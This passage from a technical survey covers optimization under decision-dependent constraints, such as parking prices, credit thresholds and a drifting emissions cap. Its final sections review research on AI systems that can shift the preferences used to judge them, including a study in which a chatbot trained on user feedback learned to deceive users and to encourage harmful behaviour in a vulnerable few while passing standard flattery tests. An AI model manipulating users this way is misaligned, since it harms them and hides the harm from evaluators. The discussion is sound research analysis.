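- The controller has to cap its multipliers without knowing how large they need to be. A cap that is too low adds an error that also grows as the steps get smaller.

If the problem is fixed, the measurements are exact and the cap is high enough, only the first error remains and smaller steps are better. Otherwise the designer has to balance noise against delay.

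Low tracking error doesn't guarantee that the grid stays within its limits, because the target itself can lie slightly outside them. Lauand and Dall'Anese add a term that discourages large multipliers, which makes the equilibrium unique and easier to follow. The term also shifts the target, so that it violates each constraint whose multiplier is positive and below the cap. The violation equals a small fixed number times that multiplier. An operator who needs the original limit to hold would have to tighten it by at least this amount, plus an allowance for tracking error.

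### Tests on a market and on San Francisco parking

Wang and colleagues tested repeated minimization and dual ascent on a simulated seller with two goods. The seller tries to maximize total sales, but a weighted sum of the two prices has to cover the average production costs plus a margin. The price of the first good affects both demand and costs. Both methods converged within a few rounds when demand and costs responded weakly to that price, but failed when either responded too strongly.

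In one run with both response parameters set to 0.7, repeated minimization quickly reached an equilibrium that Wang and colleagues describe as close to the optimum. I calculate from their parameters that the equilibrium prices are about 2.93 and 5.09, compared with 3.78 and 4.88 at the optimum. The first price is more than a fifth below its optimal value, but total sales are only about 4% lower than at the optimum.

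The same run shows how conservative the convergence condition can be. For these parameters, εβ/γ + L·ε_g is about 1.5, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence, but the first price's distance from its equilibrium shrinks to about a quarter of its previous value in every round. The theorem must hold even when the shifts in loss and constraint push the decision in the worst possible directions, which they don't do here.

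The second test used 10,224 records from one street in SFpark, San Francisco's parking price pilot. The loss grew with the squared distance between occupancy and 70%, fell with revenue, and included a small penalty for prices far from $3. The constraint capped the total time that cars occupied the spaces, and the cap rose with the price. Wang and colleagues estimated from the data that occupancy falls by about 16 percentage points for each extra dollar.

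They assumed, rather than estimated, the response that makes the constraint decision-dependent: each driver shortens the stay in proportion to the price increase. They tried several values for the strength of this response, ε. Repeated minimization converged in a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was too large. Dual ascent also converged for small ε, but more slowly. For their parameters, the condition for repeated minimization holds when ε is below about 0.48. The test therefore shows how the algorithms would behave if drivers responded in this way, but not whether drivers in San Francisco respond weakly enough for retraining to work.

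### A constraint that the learner keeps tightening

The example with the constraint x ≥ a·x′ also shows what happens to regret and violation when retraining doesn't converge. Wang and colleagues use it only to study convergence, so the scores below are not from their paper. These scores come from applying the usual definitions of regret and violation to ten rounds of the same process.

Let a = 1.2, and suppose the last decision before the game was 1. The first constraint announced to the learner is therefore x ≥ 1.2. The learner always deploys the smallest number allowed by the latest constraint, so it plays 1.2, 1.44, 1.73 and so on, up to 6.19 in the tenth round. After it plays x_t, the environment produces the constraint function

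g_t(x) = 1.2x_t − x.

The learner satisfies every constraint announced before it acts, but it violates the constraint its own action produces, since g_t(x_t) = 0.2x_t. These violations total 6.23.

The recorded constraints become stricter each time, and the last one requires x ≥ 7.43, so the benchmark for static regret is 7.43. Playing 7.43 in every round would give a total loss of about 552. The learner's total loss is about 122, so its static regret is about −430.

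This result looks excellent because the learner's own play has made the benchmark worse. The benchmark must satisfy the strictest constraint in all ten rounds, including those in which the learner was still playing small numbers. Each increase in x raises the learner's loss in one round and the benchmark's loss in all ten.

Policy regret, which accounts for how the environment would respond to the benchmark, leads to the opposite conclusion. A learner that always played 0 would produce the constraint x ≥ 0, satisfy it and have no loss. Relative to this benchmark, the regret is about +122.

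With a = 0.8, the same method works:

| After ten rounds | a = 1.2 | a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Last decision | 6.19 | 0.11 |
| Violation of the constraints announced beforehand | 0 | 0 |
| Violation of the constraints the decisions produce | 6.23 | 0 |
| Learner's total loss | 122 | 1.76 |
| Best fixed action under the recorded constraints | 7.43 | 0.64 |
| Static regret | −430 | −2.3 |
| Policy regret against always playing 0 | +122 | +1.76 |

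Static regret is negative in both cases, so its sign doesn't show which learner is doing badly. Policy regret does as the game gets longer, because it never exceeds 1.78 when a = 0.8 but grows by about 44% a round when a = 1.2.

When a = 1.2, the equilibrium still exists at 0, which is also the constrained optimum. A learner that never breaks the latest constraint can't reach it, because each announced constraint requires a higher number than the last. Moving to 0 in the first round would break the announced constraint by 1.2, but from then on the constraint would be x ≥ 0, and the learner could stay at 0 without breaking it.

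Whether the move to 0 is acceptable depends on which constraint is in force. If the environment responds at once, 0 satisfies the constraint from the first round, while the retraining learner violates it in every round. If the response takes a full round, the retraining learner never violates the constraint, and the move to 0 violates it once. The retraining learner still does badly because its loss keeps growing, and in practice it will eventually run out of allowed actions. If actions can't exceed 5, for example, the ninth constraint requires an action of at least 5.16, so no allowed action satisfies it.

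### Environments that respond gradually

A distribution map has no memory, so deploying the same decision always gives data from the same distribution. Suppose instead that demand closes only a tenth of the gap to its final level each quarter, as in the earlier model of performative prediction with memory.

In the parking example, this makes retraining safer. After the city lowers its price from $4 to $3, demand at a price of zero rises by only half a point in the first quarter, so occupancy reaches 80.5% instead of 85%. The city then raises the price to $3.05, and later increases bring it smoothly towards $3.33. Total violation is 3.33 points, half the earlier figure. The price would now converge even if drivers' delayed response were stronger than their immediate one.

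In the tightening example, the constraint tightens without end even if it responds slowly to the learner's decisions. If the limit moves a tenth of the way to 1.2 times the latest decision each round, x grows by 2% a round instead of 20%. It reaches only 1.22 after ten rounds and takes about 92 rounds to reach 6.19. Someone running a short trial could easily mistake this growth for noise.

Retraining uses the latest data but doesn't account for how the data will keep changing. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (He, Bolognani and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that does. Each member of a population has a state, such as an opinion, that depends on its previous value and the latest decision. If the decision stays fixed, the population settles into a steady state. The goal is to find the decision with the best result in that steady state, which the learner can observe only by waiting.

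One method is gradient descent with two terms. The first measures how a change in the decision would affect the loss if the population stayed as it is now. The second estimates how the change would affect the loss by shifting the population's steady state. Ordinary retraining uses only the first term, so it can settle on a worse decision. To compute the second term, the learner needs to know how sensitive the steady state is to the decision, but it doesn't need a full model of the population. In some systems, it can estimate this sensitivity from past decisions and their results.

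He and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of the steady-state loss falls as 1/√T over T rounds, the same rate as for stochastic gradient descent on fixed data. The gap between the current population and its steady state shrinks more slowly, as T^{−1/4}. Both results require the influence of the past to fade at a steady rate. They guarantee only that small changes to the decision will eventually make little difference, so a very different decision might still be better.

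In one simulation, a political party adjusts its positions to appeal to 1,000 voters. Voters who like its positions move towards them, and voters who dislike them move away. The new method came closer to the best available solution than two forms of retraining did, but its advantage was smaller when voters were more easily influenced. In that case, a retraining method that waited five rounds between updates also split the voters into two groups.

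In another simulation, a recommender set prices for 100 items while a user gradually shifted towards cheaper ones. Retraining raised the prices of the items the user chose most often, without accounting for how those prices would affect later choices. Retraining settled well short of the best solution, while the new method came close to it.

Both simulations had fixed limits on the decision, such as a total budget for the prices, which the learner could enforce by projection. Neither limited the population's response, for example by capping occupancy. He and colleagues leave such constraints to future work, so their guarantees do not yet cover a learner that must anticipate how its decisions will tighten a limit.

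## Certifying safety from data that deployment changes

Retraining can lead a learner to a decision that satisfies the limit that decision produces, but the learner may break several limits on the way. An operator often has to know that the next decision is safe before deploying it, but all the available data come from earlier decisions, and the new one will change the data by an unknown amount.

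The operator could deploy the decision, wait for the response and measure it. This requires no assumption about sensitivity, but the operator discovers a violation only after it has happened. Certifying a decision in advance requires either an estimate of the response or an upper bound on it.

### Estimating the response with trial deployments

Yan and Cao (2023), in *Zero-Regret Performative Prediction Under Inequality Constraints*, estimate how the data respond to decisions in a problem where that response affects only the loss. The learner knows the constraint function g in advance, and no decision changes it. In one of their examples, an investor's purchases lower the assets' returns but do not change the limits on trading costs and portfolio variance. The variance limit stays fixed only because, in the model, purchases change the average returns but not their variance. If heavy buying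 also made an asset more volatile, the constraint would change and the theorem would not apply.

The benchmark is the constrained optimum x_o. Yan and Cao call the excess loss performative regret:

performative regret = Σ (E[PR(x_t)] − PR(x_o)),

where PR(x) is the expected loss of decision x on the data that x produces. It equals policy regret when the environment responds at once and has no memory.

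They assume that the data shift in proportion to the decision, so that z = z₀ + Ax. Here z₀ comes from a fixed distribution, and the learner knows neither that distribution nor the matrix A. Before the first round, the learner deploys x = 0 and collects n data points to represent z₀. Each round then has four steps:

1. The learner deploys x_t and records a data point z_t.
2. It deploys a slightly different decision, x_t + u_t, and records z_t′. On average z_t′ − z_t equals Au_t, so the learner adjusts its estimate of A to fit this difference better.
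3. It uses the estimate to work out how a change in x would affect the loss, including the effect of moving the data.
4. It takes a gradient step on the loss plus λ times the constraint function. It then raises the multiplier λ if x_t broke the constraint, and usually lowers it if there was slack. This is called a primal-dual update.

Regret is of order √T + T/n, and long-term violation is of order √T + T^{3/4}/√n. Setting n = √T makes both of order √T. The learner then needs √T + 2T data points in total, which is 20,100 for T = 10,000 rounds.

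Larger perturbations reduce the amount of data needed to estimate A. In the parking example, A is −5 points of demand per dollar. Suppose the city compares pairs of quarters with prices 25 cents apart, and demand also varies at random with a standard deviation of 4 points. It would need about 500 pairs to reduce the standard error of A to 1 point per dollar. With prices a dollar apart, it would need about 32.

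Larger perturbations can add regret and violation that the bounds leave out. The sums for regret and violation include x_t but not x_t + u_t, although the learner deploys both. The theorem also requires the perturbations to keep a minimum average size, so the total regret and violation they add can grow in proportion to T. For example, suppose the best price is exactly at a legal minimum, and each trial price is 25 cents above or below it at random. Over 10,000 rounds, the trial prices fall short of the minimum by about $1,250 in total, none of which is included in the violation score for x_t.

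In two simulations with up to a million rounds, average regret fell to about a thousandth of its initial value. A version of the algorithm that ignored the shift in the data did worse, and its average regret stopped falling when the data responded strongly to its decisions.

The algorithm doesn't need to know the sensitivity in advance, but it assumes that the shift is linear and can underestimate the sensitivity if it isn't. For example, if drivers ignore small price changes and react strongly to large ones, small perturbations give too low a value for A. A constant error in the gradient makes the regret bound linear in T. The bound on long-term violation rises only to order T^{3/4}, provided the loss is still strongly convex, because the learner always knows the constraint.

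A learner can also do without the linear model. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), Jagadeesan and colleagues assume only a known sensitivity and a Lipschitz loss. After deploying one model, the learner can evaluate every other model on the resulting data. The sensitivity limits how much each model's loss could differ on the data its own deployment would produce. The learner can therefore rule out many models without deploying them, but may rule out the best one if the assumed sensitivity is too low.

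### Leaving room for the effect of the next decision

When the constraint changes, a wrong estimate can make a decision unsafe. In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) handle this by starting from a safe decision and leaving a margin at every step.

Their main example is a bank with a model that estimates each applicant's chance of default. The bank automatically approves applicants whose estimate is at most 1 − λ and sends the others to human reviewers. A lower threshold λ means more automatic approvals and more risk. The risk R(λ) is the expected loss from automatic approvals among the people who apply when the threshold is λ, and the bank wants to keep it at or below α. It starts at λ = 1, where the loss is zero. Each round then has three steps:

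1. The bank deploys the current threshold, λ_{t−1}, and collects n records.
2. For each lower threshold λ, it calculates a risk bound, V(λ) = (average loss of λ on these records) + c + τ(λ_{t−1} − λ).
3. It chooses the lowest threshold with V(λ) ≤ α. If this is lower than the current threshold by more than a set minimum, Δλ, the bank deploys it and repeats the process. Otherwise it stops.

The term c allows for sampling error. The last term, which Li and colleagues call the performativity guard, allows for the effect of deploying the new threshold.

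The guarantee assumes a sensitivity γ. For any fixed approval rule, the distribution of losses can move by at most γ per unit change in the deployed threshold, measured by the earth mover's distance. If the new threshold λ_t is lower than the old one by s, its risk is therefore at most γs higher on its own data than on the old data. Its average loss on the records plus c equals α − τs, because the bank chose it so that V = α. Unless the sampling error exceeds c, this gives

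R(λ_t) ≤ α − τs + γs = α − (τ − γ)s.

If τ is at least γ, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold the bank deploys has risk at most α on the data that threshold produces. The final risk is also at least α − Δα, where Δα = 2τΔλ + 2c, so the bank doesn't end up far more cautious than necessary.

The same rule fixes the problem with retraining in the parking example, where the city has long charged $4 and γ is 5 points per dollar. The table leaves out sampling error.

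| Guard τ, in points per dollar | Next price | Occupancy once drivers have adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (retraining) | $3.00 | 85% |
| 2 | $3.17 | 82.5% |
| 5 | $3.33 | 80% |
| 10 | $3.50 | 77.5% |

A guard of 5 takes the city to the equilibrium in one step. A guard of 10 takes longer but never breaks the limit.

If τ is below γ, the risk can exceed α by up to (γ − τ)s. With a guard of 2, the excess is 3 points per dollar times 83 cents, or 2.5 points. The procedure doesn't correct this, because it only moves away from the safe start. In the next round, the city would find that $3.17 is too low, keep it anyway and stop.

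Li and colleagues suggest choosing τ from knowledge of the problem. If data from successive deployments show the risk of a fixed rule rising by more than τ times the step, then τ is too small. Such data can't prove that τ is large enough, because the next step might provoke a stronger response than any before.

### The credit-default experiment

Li and colleagues tested the procedure on a public dataset of about 150,000 borrowers, 10,000 of whom became seriously delinquent. They used a subset in which half the borrowers were delinquent, and simulated the applicants' response. Each applicant could lower the model's estimate of their risk by up to 0.3, and did so if this brought it below the cut-off for automatic approval.

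The risk limit was α = 0.3, with n = 2,000 records per round, δ = 0.1 and Δα = 0.082. Sampling error accounts for about 0.07 of Δα. The measured sensitivity was at most 1.38. With τ at or above this value, the risk stayed below the limit and the final threshold was not too cautious. Larger values of τ led to smaller steps and more rounds. The final risk also stayed within the limit for τ = 0.5, 0.8 and 1, which the theorem doesn't cover. The worst-case sensitivity apparently overstated the response along the path the thresholds took.

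The limit of 0.3 allowed automatic approval for up to 60% of delinquent borrowers, because the loss counts those approvals as a share of all applicants and half of the applicants were delinquent. The researchers could measure the sensitivity directly because they had written the response themselves, but a real bank can't measure it before it lowers its threshold.

A second test used a more realistic delinquency rate of 6.4% and limited the average loss in the worst 10% of cases. For this measure, the theorem requires τ to be at least ten times γ, because the whole shift in losses could fall on those cases. The measured γ was at most 0.205, so τ must be at least 2.05. The procedure again kept the risk within its limit, but it needed 10,000 records per round.

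### Limits that must hold with high probability

*Performative Scenario Optimization* uses sampled cases to handle a requirement such as having a free space in 95% of hours. In each round, the learner collects N cases under its current decision. It then deploys the decision with the lowest loss among those that would have satisfied the constraint in all N cases.

If the problem is convex, a standard formula gives the number of cases needed. To be 99% confident that the new decision breaks the constraint in at most 5% of cases, the learner needs 90 cases when it chooses one number, such as a price, and about 370 when it chooses ten numbers.

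This certificate applies to the old distribution, before the new decision has had any effect. Suppose a change of one unit in the deployed decision can change the probability of meeting the constraint by at most L_P. The new decision then breaks the constraint on its own data with probability at most

0.05 + L_P × (distance moved).

If L_P is 10 percentage points per dollar, a 50-cent price cut could raise the violation rate from 5% to 10%.

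The method aims for a self-consistent solution, or equilibrium, where the learner's decision stops changing, so the second term disappears and the limit holds. The paper proves that the decisions converge to this solution if a change in the deployed decision always leads to a smaller change in the next one. This condition is harder to meet when L_P is large, and it is the one that can fail if the designer underestimates the sensitivity. The decisions may then never converge, in which case each certificate will describe conditions that its decision has already changed.

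The proof also assumes that, as N grows, the learner's choice approaches the best decision that meets the limit in 95% of cases. This is generally false, because the choice must satisfy every sampled case, and that requirement becomes stricter as the sample grows. If hourly demand is equally likely to be anywhere within 10 points of its average, the 95% limit requires 9 points of spare room, but the sampled requirement approaches 10 as the sample grows. The learner's choice is then safer than the limit requires, but its loss is higher than necessary.

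The paper tests the method on a simulated filter for harmful prompts to a language model, with attackers who reword their prompts in response to the filter. The filter soon stabilized. However, the rewording in the paper's formulas makes harmful prompts easier to classify correctly, so the test is weak evidence about attackers who try to evade the filter.

### How much data an equilibrium guarantee needs

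Stronger responses also make it harder to learn where the equilibrium is. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) shows this for conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to turn its forecasts into ranges that contain the true value with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The paper defines the sensitivity L as the most that the probability of any event can change per unit change in the model.

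One method first retrains the model until it is close to the equilibrium, then sets the ranges using fresh data from that model's deployment. The ranges have 90% coverage on those data for any L. At the equilibrium, a distance r away, coverage is at least 90% minus Lr, which is 85% for L = 0.5 and r = 0.1.

If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee coverage at the equilibrium for every possible response, unless it gives useless ranges that include every possible value. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 1 percentage point above the forecast, up to a maximum of 99%. Retraining raises the forecast until it reaches 99%. If the chance is instead 1 point below the forecast, down to a minimum of 1%, retraining lowers the forecast to 1%. The two coins behave almost identically at any forecast, but a useful prediction at the equilibrium must be heads for one and tails for the other. However many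 flips the learner sees, the 1-point offset from the forecast could be replaced by one too small for it to detect.

When L is below 1, a difference of δ between two possible environments becomes δ/(1 − L) at the equilibrium. With L = 0.9, a 1-point difference grows to 10 points, so the learner has to measure ten times as precisely, which takes about 100 times as much data. With L = 0.5, it takes four times as much. A designer who assumes L = 0.5 when the true value is 0.9 therefore collects about 1/25 of the data needed.

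In a partly simulated credit-scoring test, the coverage of ranges based on old data fell well below 90% as applicants manipulated their data more. Mahrous and Di Pietro's method kept coverage close to 90% by giving wider ranges.

### When only the system's own behaviour changes

Certification is easier if deployment changes how often a system takes each action but not what happens when it does. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use records from a safe policy to certify a new one before anyone has tried it. Each policy's probability of taking each action is known, so the system can reweight the records to match the new policy.

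Suppose a city charges $3 in 10% of quarters and $4 in the rest. The block is too full in 40% of the $3 quarters and never at $4. If the city charged $3 in 25% of quarters, each $3 record would count 2.5 times as much, and the estimated violation rate would rise from 4% to 10%.

The method limits how much more likely any action can be under the new policy than under the safe one. It starts with a strict limit and loosens it until the estimated risk, plus an allowance for the unseen next case, reaches the tolerance. The expected loss then stays within the tolerance even with few records, although an unlucky set of records can still produce a policy that exceeds it. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, seek a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability in each round, but they prove it only in the limit as the number of rounds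 grows, so it does not ensure safety in the first deployments.

Prinster and colleagues assume a stationary environment, which amounts to setting its sensitivity to zero. If using the $3 price more often brings regular users back, the block will be too full in more than 40% of the $3 quarters, and reweighting the old records cannot reveal this.

### What a learner must know to start safely

Several of these methods start from a decision the operator already knows is safe. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, show why a learner that must satisfy an unknown constraint in every round needs such a starting point, and why it isn't enough on its own.

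In their setting, the constraint function is unknown but fixed, and the learner gets a noisy reading of its value at each action it plays. The learner also has a list of possible constraint functions, which may be infinite, and a set of actions that are safe under all of them. As readings come in, it discards the functions that don't fit. It then keeps track of two sets:

- The optimistic set contains every action that at least one remaining function allows.
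- The pessimistic set contains only the actions that all remaining functions allow.

An ordinary online learning algorithm recommends an action from the optimistic set, and the learner converts it into one from the pessimistic set. For a linear constraint, the learner shrinks the recommended action towards zero until it is certainly safe. With high probability, the learner never breaks the constraint, and its regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors, compared with the best earlier rate of T^{2/3}. The regret bound is inversely proportional to the radius of the initial safe set.

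If the only action known to be safe is zero, the method can fail completely. Suppose the constraint is f·a ≤ 0 with f unknown. At a = 0, f·a is zero for every f, so the readings contain only noise and the learner can never safely try another action.

Sridharan and Yoo prove that this problem is general. Suppose a set of safe actions includes the initial ones, and even knowing the constraint exactly on that set wouldn't let a learner prove that any action outside it is safe. If every action in the set loses at least c more per round than the best allowed action, every safe learner has regret of at least cT. A learner that only has to keep long-term violation low can avoid this problem by playing directly from the optimistic set and learning from its violations, which total about √T for linear constraints, up to logarithmic factors.

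In the parking example, the city might know only that $8 is safe. Once drivers have adjusted, the block is 10% full at that price. If the city also knows that each dollar off the price raises occupancy by at most 20 points, it can safely charge $4.50. Occupancy at that price settles at 62.5%, so about $3.63 is safe too, and further cuts made the same way bring the price towards $3.33. Without a limit on how fast occupancy can rise, even an exact measurement of occupancy at $8 wouldn't prove that $7.99 is safe.

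If the limit is too low, the city rules out the true constraint function, and its pessimistic set can contain unsafe prices. Demand actually rises by 15 points per dollar. A city that assumed at most 10 would conclude that $1 was safe, although demand at that price would be 115% of the available spaces.

The constraint is fixed in this example only because the city waits until drivers have adjusted. Suppose instead that demand at a price of zero closes a tenth of the gap to its final level each quarter, and the city measures occupancy one quarter after lowering the price to $4.50. The block is then about 47% full, instead of the 62.5% it would reach once drivers had adjusted. Using the correct limit of 20 points per dollar, the city would conclude that $2.84 was safe, but at that price the block would eventually be 87% full.

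## When a system can loosen the standard it is judged by

Several of the methods described so far test a decision against the limit that the decision itself produces. This detects the problem when a city's low price brings drivers back, but it assumes that the resulting limit is the right one to meet. In the tightening example, the learner's actions made the limit stricter. If they loosen it instead, the learner can meet the current limit in every round and still end up far outside the original one.

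### A cap that rises with use

The following example illustrates the problem and does not come from a published paper. Suppose a factory may emit 1 unit of smoke a month plus 0.9 times what it emitted the month before, because the regulator treats recent levels as normal. The factory earns more the more it emits. It starts from zero and always emits exactly what the cap allows, so

x_t = 1 + 0.9x_{t−1} = 10(1 − 0.9^t).

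Emissions rise from 1 to 1.9 to 2.71 over the first three months, reach 8.78 in month 20 and continue toward 10. The factory never exceeds the cap in force at the time. The table shows how the same 20 months score against four different caps.

| Cap used for scoring | Total excess over 20 months |
|---|---|
| The original cap of 1 | 101 |
| The cap in force each month | 0 |
| The cap that each month's emissions lead to | 0 |
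| A cap of 5 set by an outside body | 33 |

If smoke above 1 unit harmed people at the start, it still does in month 20. A bound of zero violation is true here, but the neighbours can learn almost nothing from it about their safety.

Regret doesn't reveal the problem either. The static regret benchmark must satisfy every recorded cap, including the first, so it emits 1 unit a month and 20 in total. The factory emits about 121. If the loss is −x, its static regret is about −101, which is the excess over the original cap with the sign reversed. Policy regret identified the bad learner in the tightening example, but here it is even more misleading than static regret. A factory that always emitted 10 would sustain a cap of 10, so constant emissions of 10 count as allowed. Against that benchmark, the factory has a regret of about +79, which treats raising emissions too slowly as its only fault.

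The convergence theorem of Wang and colleagues also applies if the loss is curved, for example (20 − x)². The cap moves by 0.9 for each unit of emissions, which is below the threshold of 1, so repeated constrained minimization converges to the equilibrium at 10. In general, if the cap is 1 plus a times the last action, emissions settle at 1/(1 − a), which is 2 for a = 0.5 and 100 for a = 0.99. The theorem guarantees that the loosening stops, but it may stop far from the original cap.

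The cap rises by 0.9 in the second month and by only 0.14 in the twentieth, so an inspector who compared each month with the one before would be reassured. The factory can also weaken the rule without planning to, just by looking one month ahead and taking what the rule allows.

### The choice among standards

Scoring the factory against the original cap would expose the drift, but it would also preserve any mistake in that cap. The regulator may have overestimated the harm or missed a kind of harm that only later measurements revealed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises the same objection to AI systems built around a fixed set of values or a user's past preferences. A system that closely follows those preferences becomes less aligned with society as society changes.

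The current cap can change with new evidence, but the factory's own past emissions also count as evidence of what is acceptable. Testing an action against the cap it would lead to makes sense when the limit describes a physical fact, such as whether a block has free parking spaces. When the limit records what people have got used to, any level they would get used to passes this test, which here means anything up to 10.

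An outside body could set a cap that the factory cannot change, but it may choose the wrong cap. The body also has to stay beyond the factory's influence and be able to observe the harm it is supposed to limit.

The factory could also be judged against the cap that would have applied if it had never operated. This requires separating two kinds of change, which Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call exogenous and endogenous. A hospital's patients change exogenously as the population ages, and endogenously if a system for prioritizing patients changes who turns up. Suppose new medical evidence alone would have raised the factory's cap by 0.05 a month. The cap without the factory would then be 1.95 in month 20. The regulator observes only the actual cap, which mixes both effects, so it has to estimate what the cap would have been without the factory.

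### Preferences that an AI system can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the fullest treatment of this choice. In its setting, the standard is a person's preferences, which the system has to satisfy but can also change.

Carroll and colleagues start from a Markov decision process, the usual model of an agent whose actions earn rewards and change the state it faces next. They add a set Θ of cognitive states. A cognitive state θ covers whatever affects the person's judgment, including beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The AI's actions can change θ, so the same person may score the same action differently at different times. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

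In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores this at −100, but he scores it at +100 once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist. If the AI does this for 20 rounds, the total is −100 + 19 × 100 = 1,800 by Bob's preferences at each moment, −2,000 by his original preferences and +2,000 by his final ones.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could pursue in such a case.

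| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on improving on that course |
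| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person at each moment, looking one step ahead | Some influence pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | A reward function chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person the AI could bring about | May permit only inaction |

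A system with a frozen objective can still have an incentive to influence people, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then scores each step at −10. Freezing the objective also fails if the initial preferences are bad. If the AI learns the preferences of another man, Bob, after he has become a conspiracy theorist, it will act to keep him one. Asking Bob again later may not help, because he may still give the same answer.

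Another approach is to shorten the AI's planning horizon. Influencing Bob benefits the AI only from the third round, so an AI that plans two rounds ahead has no reason to do it. Carroll and colleagues prove a partial converse for a simple class of problems with two reward functions. If changing the person gives a higher long-run average reward than any policy that leaves the person alone, real-time reward favours the change once the horizon is long enough. But short horizons also cause problems. Clickbait gets a click immediately, and only a system that plans further ahead takes into account the trust it loses. The factory is another example, since it plans only for the current month.

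Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. It accepts a policy only if the policy scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reachable reward function. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other can beat under one reward function without scoring lower under another. This allows influence that all versions of the person would welcome.

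A similar rule works well for the factory. Every cap it can bring about is at least 1, so emissions of 1 satisfy all of them. When the possible standards differ only in strictness, unanimity means meeting the strictest one. Bob's two sets of preferences, however, are opposed, and doing nothing is the only policy acceptable under both. The rule also needs a clear definition of "doing nothing", which is hard to give for a system that people already rely on.

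The difficulty remains even if the designer knows all the reward functions and how they change, as Carroll and colleagues assume. They conclude that designers must either accept very cautious systems or decide which kinds of influence are legitimate. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues for tackling the second problem directly, by measuring and governing how AI systems affect the way preferences form.

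### Fixing the cost model before training

Developers of language models usually keep the standard out of the system's reach by settling it before training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training steers the language model towards responses with high predicted reward. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, added a constraint in three steps:

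1. Paid crowdworkers marked each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. They also ranked responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
2. The researchers trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model C on the safety data. A positive cost means a harmful response.
3. They trained the language model to maximize the average of R while keeping the average of C at or below −d, where d sets how strict the limit is. They enforced the limit with an adjustable weight on C, as in dual ascent.

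Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but they constrained the average cost instead because the stricter rule is hard to enforce. Safe responses can therefore offset harmful ones, just as safe rounds can offset harmful ones when violation is summed over the long term.

The cost model stays the same throughout the third step, and *BeaverTails* (2023), which uses the same method, calls it "static". But Dai and colleagues replaced it between rounds. They ran the whole procedure three times, each time collecting responses from the latest language model and training new reward and cost models on them. From the second round, they also added prompts that researchers had found to provoke harmful answers. The share of responses on a test set that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

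During a round, the language model cannot change the cost model, but it can shift towards responses that are absent from the cost model's training data and may be scored incorrectly. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses this problem for reward models. A reward model fitted to old responses is generally not the best fit for new ones, so training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data. The same reasoning applies to a cost model, and the language model could then cause harm that the constraint does not capture.

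Most successors to Safe RLHF change how the limit is enforced. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires a guarantee that the trained model meets the limit with high probability, but it still measures harm with a cost model learned beforehand. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates each response.

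The method in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) comes closer to a continuous update. It keeps adapting the reward model to the language model's latest responses during training, without asking people for new judgments. This made training faster and improved results on a separate test set. However, the experiment had a reward to maximize and no cost limit.

An update of this kind improves the estimate of a standard without changing it, like recalibrating the factory's smoke meter. New judgments, however, can change the standard. The crowdworkers in Safe RLHF worked from written categories of harm, which limits how far their judgments can drift. But if the new judgments come from users who have grown used to the system, retraining can carry the system's effect on their expectations into the standard, much as the regulator's formula does for smoke.

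Repeated updates may also fail to converge. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) treats the process as performative prediction, in which each reward model leads to a new language model, which produces new data. The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues guarantees convergence under retraining only when similar models produce similar data. This condition generally fails because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the best policy. It would presumably fail for cost models too, since they also determine the best policy.

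### Simulated users and simulated opinions

Some developers train on feedback from users as well as from paid workers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the risks in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had one language model play the users and give ratings, and repeatedly trained another, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

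In one setting, a user asks for advice about doing something harmful, such as trying smoking. A user who goes ahead enjoys it and rates the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Here the system does change its judge, because its advice alters the experience that shapes the later rating. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setup is unrealistic.

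In another setting, users talked to the chatbot as they would to a therapist. The researchers made only 2% of users vulnerable, meaning that these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. It learned to recognize them from their background and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while treating almost everyone else properly. An average can hide this pattern. A system that harmed every one of these users and nobody else would meet a limit that allowed harm in 5% of conversations. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this chatbot and the original.

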